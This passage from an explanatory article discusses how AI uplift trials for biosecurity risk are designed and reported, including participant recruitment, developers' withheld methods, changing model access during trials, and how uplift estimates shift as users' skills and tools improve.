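| AI training | A four-hour course for both arms, with no examples from the study |
| Existing AI experience | Measured for each participant and tested as a moderator |
| Models | Model families from three developers, with the dates when new ones were added |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off |
| Extra scaffolding or tools | Study laptops and phones with access through a custom homepage; no claim to cover additional scaffolding |

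McCaslin and colleagues also want researchers to define "novice" and explain how they recruited participants. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an estimate represents a beginner with a chatbot or a practised user with special access.

### Developers' own trials

AI developers also run uplift trials, but their reports tend to receive more criticism than praise on this point. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes a controlled trial of AI assistance in acquiring and planning bioweapons. McCaslin and colleagues think such tests can be informative, but warn that their value may be limited if outsiders can't examine the methods. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, cite Anthropic as an example of a developer whose published results leave out key methodological details because of safety concerns. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise evaluations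 by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

Safety is a good reason to withhold a dangerous protocol, but it hardly applies to the five items in the table. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that participants had four hours of training or used a chatbot every day. For sensitive details in benchmark reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share them with an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. The same approach could work for uplift trials.

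An uplift estimate also depends on who is recruited. Some of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that practical constraints can lead organisations to use their own employees as participants, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. If a developer reports that a model doubled participants' scores, and those participants were its own staff, the result is close to an estimate for trained users, and ordinary novices might gain much less. If the participants rarely used AI, a skilled attacker might gain much more.

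Developers also use the word "uplift" differently. According to the guidelines, OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means an improvement in a model's performance from one version to the next. A reader who took OpenAI's "uplift" to mean an improvement in what people can do would be comparing unrelated quantities.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies with them, three of which weren't expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so readers can learn little even from the interviews about how developers choose and train participants.

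### How an estimate ages

Uplift can change after a trial ends even if the model doesn't. Take the unskilled user from the section on refusals, who had a 60% chance of getting through the asking step, 50% for judging and 80% for acting, and gained 21.6 points. Suppose a year of practice raises asking to 75%, and an interface that highlights doubtful claims raises judging to 60%. With the same model, uplift is now

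0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.10) = 32.4 points,

or one and a half times as much.

The comparison also changes over time. If search engines start to include AI answers and 20% of people succeed without the model instead of 10%, the original user's uplift falls from 21.6 to 19.2 points, even though nobody has become less capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers sometimes try to keep the comparison fixed by limiting controls to the kind of online resources available in 2023, though parts of the internet already looked quite different by 2025. A fixed comparison makes it easier to track AI's total contribution over time, but is less useful for measuring what a new model adds to the tools people already have.

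The models available to participants can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Their estimate therefore reflects a mixture of models that no user had throughout. Freezing the models would have made the estimate easier to interpret, but it would have described systems that were already being replaced.

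Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using earlier trials to estimate how the two are related. This could shorten the process by months for small updates, and they would still run human trials when a forecast crossed a safety limit. But a model's benchmark scores don't rise when its users become more skilled, so a forecast based only on those scores would give the same uplift for the same model every year. The forecast would also need some measure of users' skill and their interface.

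The gap between people's scores with a model and the model's score alone can give a rough idea of how much an uplift estimate might rise with better elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 18 points below the best model alone on LAB-Bench. Novices who learned to choose that model and get its answers reliably could close some or all of that gap without any new technology. Where people already match the model's score, better elicitation has less obvious room to help.

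It also helps to describe why participants failed, because this can show which parts of an estimate are likely to become outdated. A participant who never sends a photograph may start doing so when the interface asks for one, but one who contaminates every cell culture needs practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer description to statistical tests partly because they think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a developer eventually has to decide whether to release a model, and a description of five people can't show how many others would behave the same way.

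To measure ageing directly, researchers could repeat a trial with the same model and new users recruited by the same rules. If success without AI hadn't changed, detecting the rise from 21.6 to 32.4 points would take about 620 people with the model across the two trials. Developers often retire old models, which would make a repeat trial impossible, but open-weight models stay available. Including one in each major trial would let researchers measure how much more people get from the same model as their skills and tools improve.
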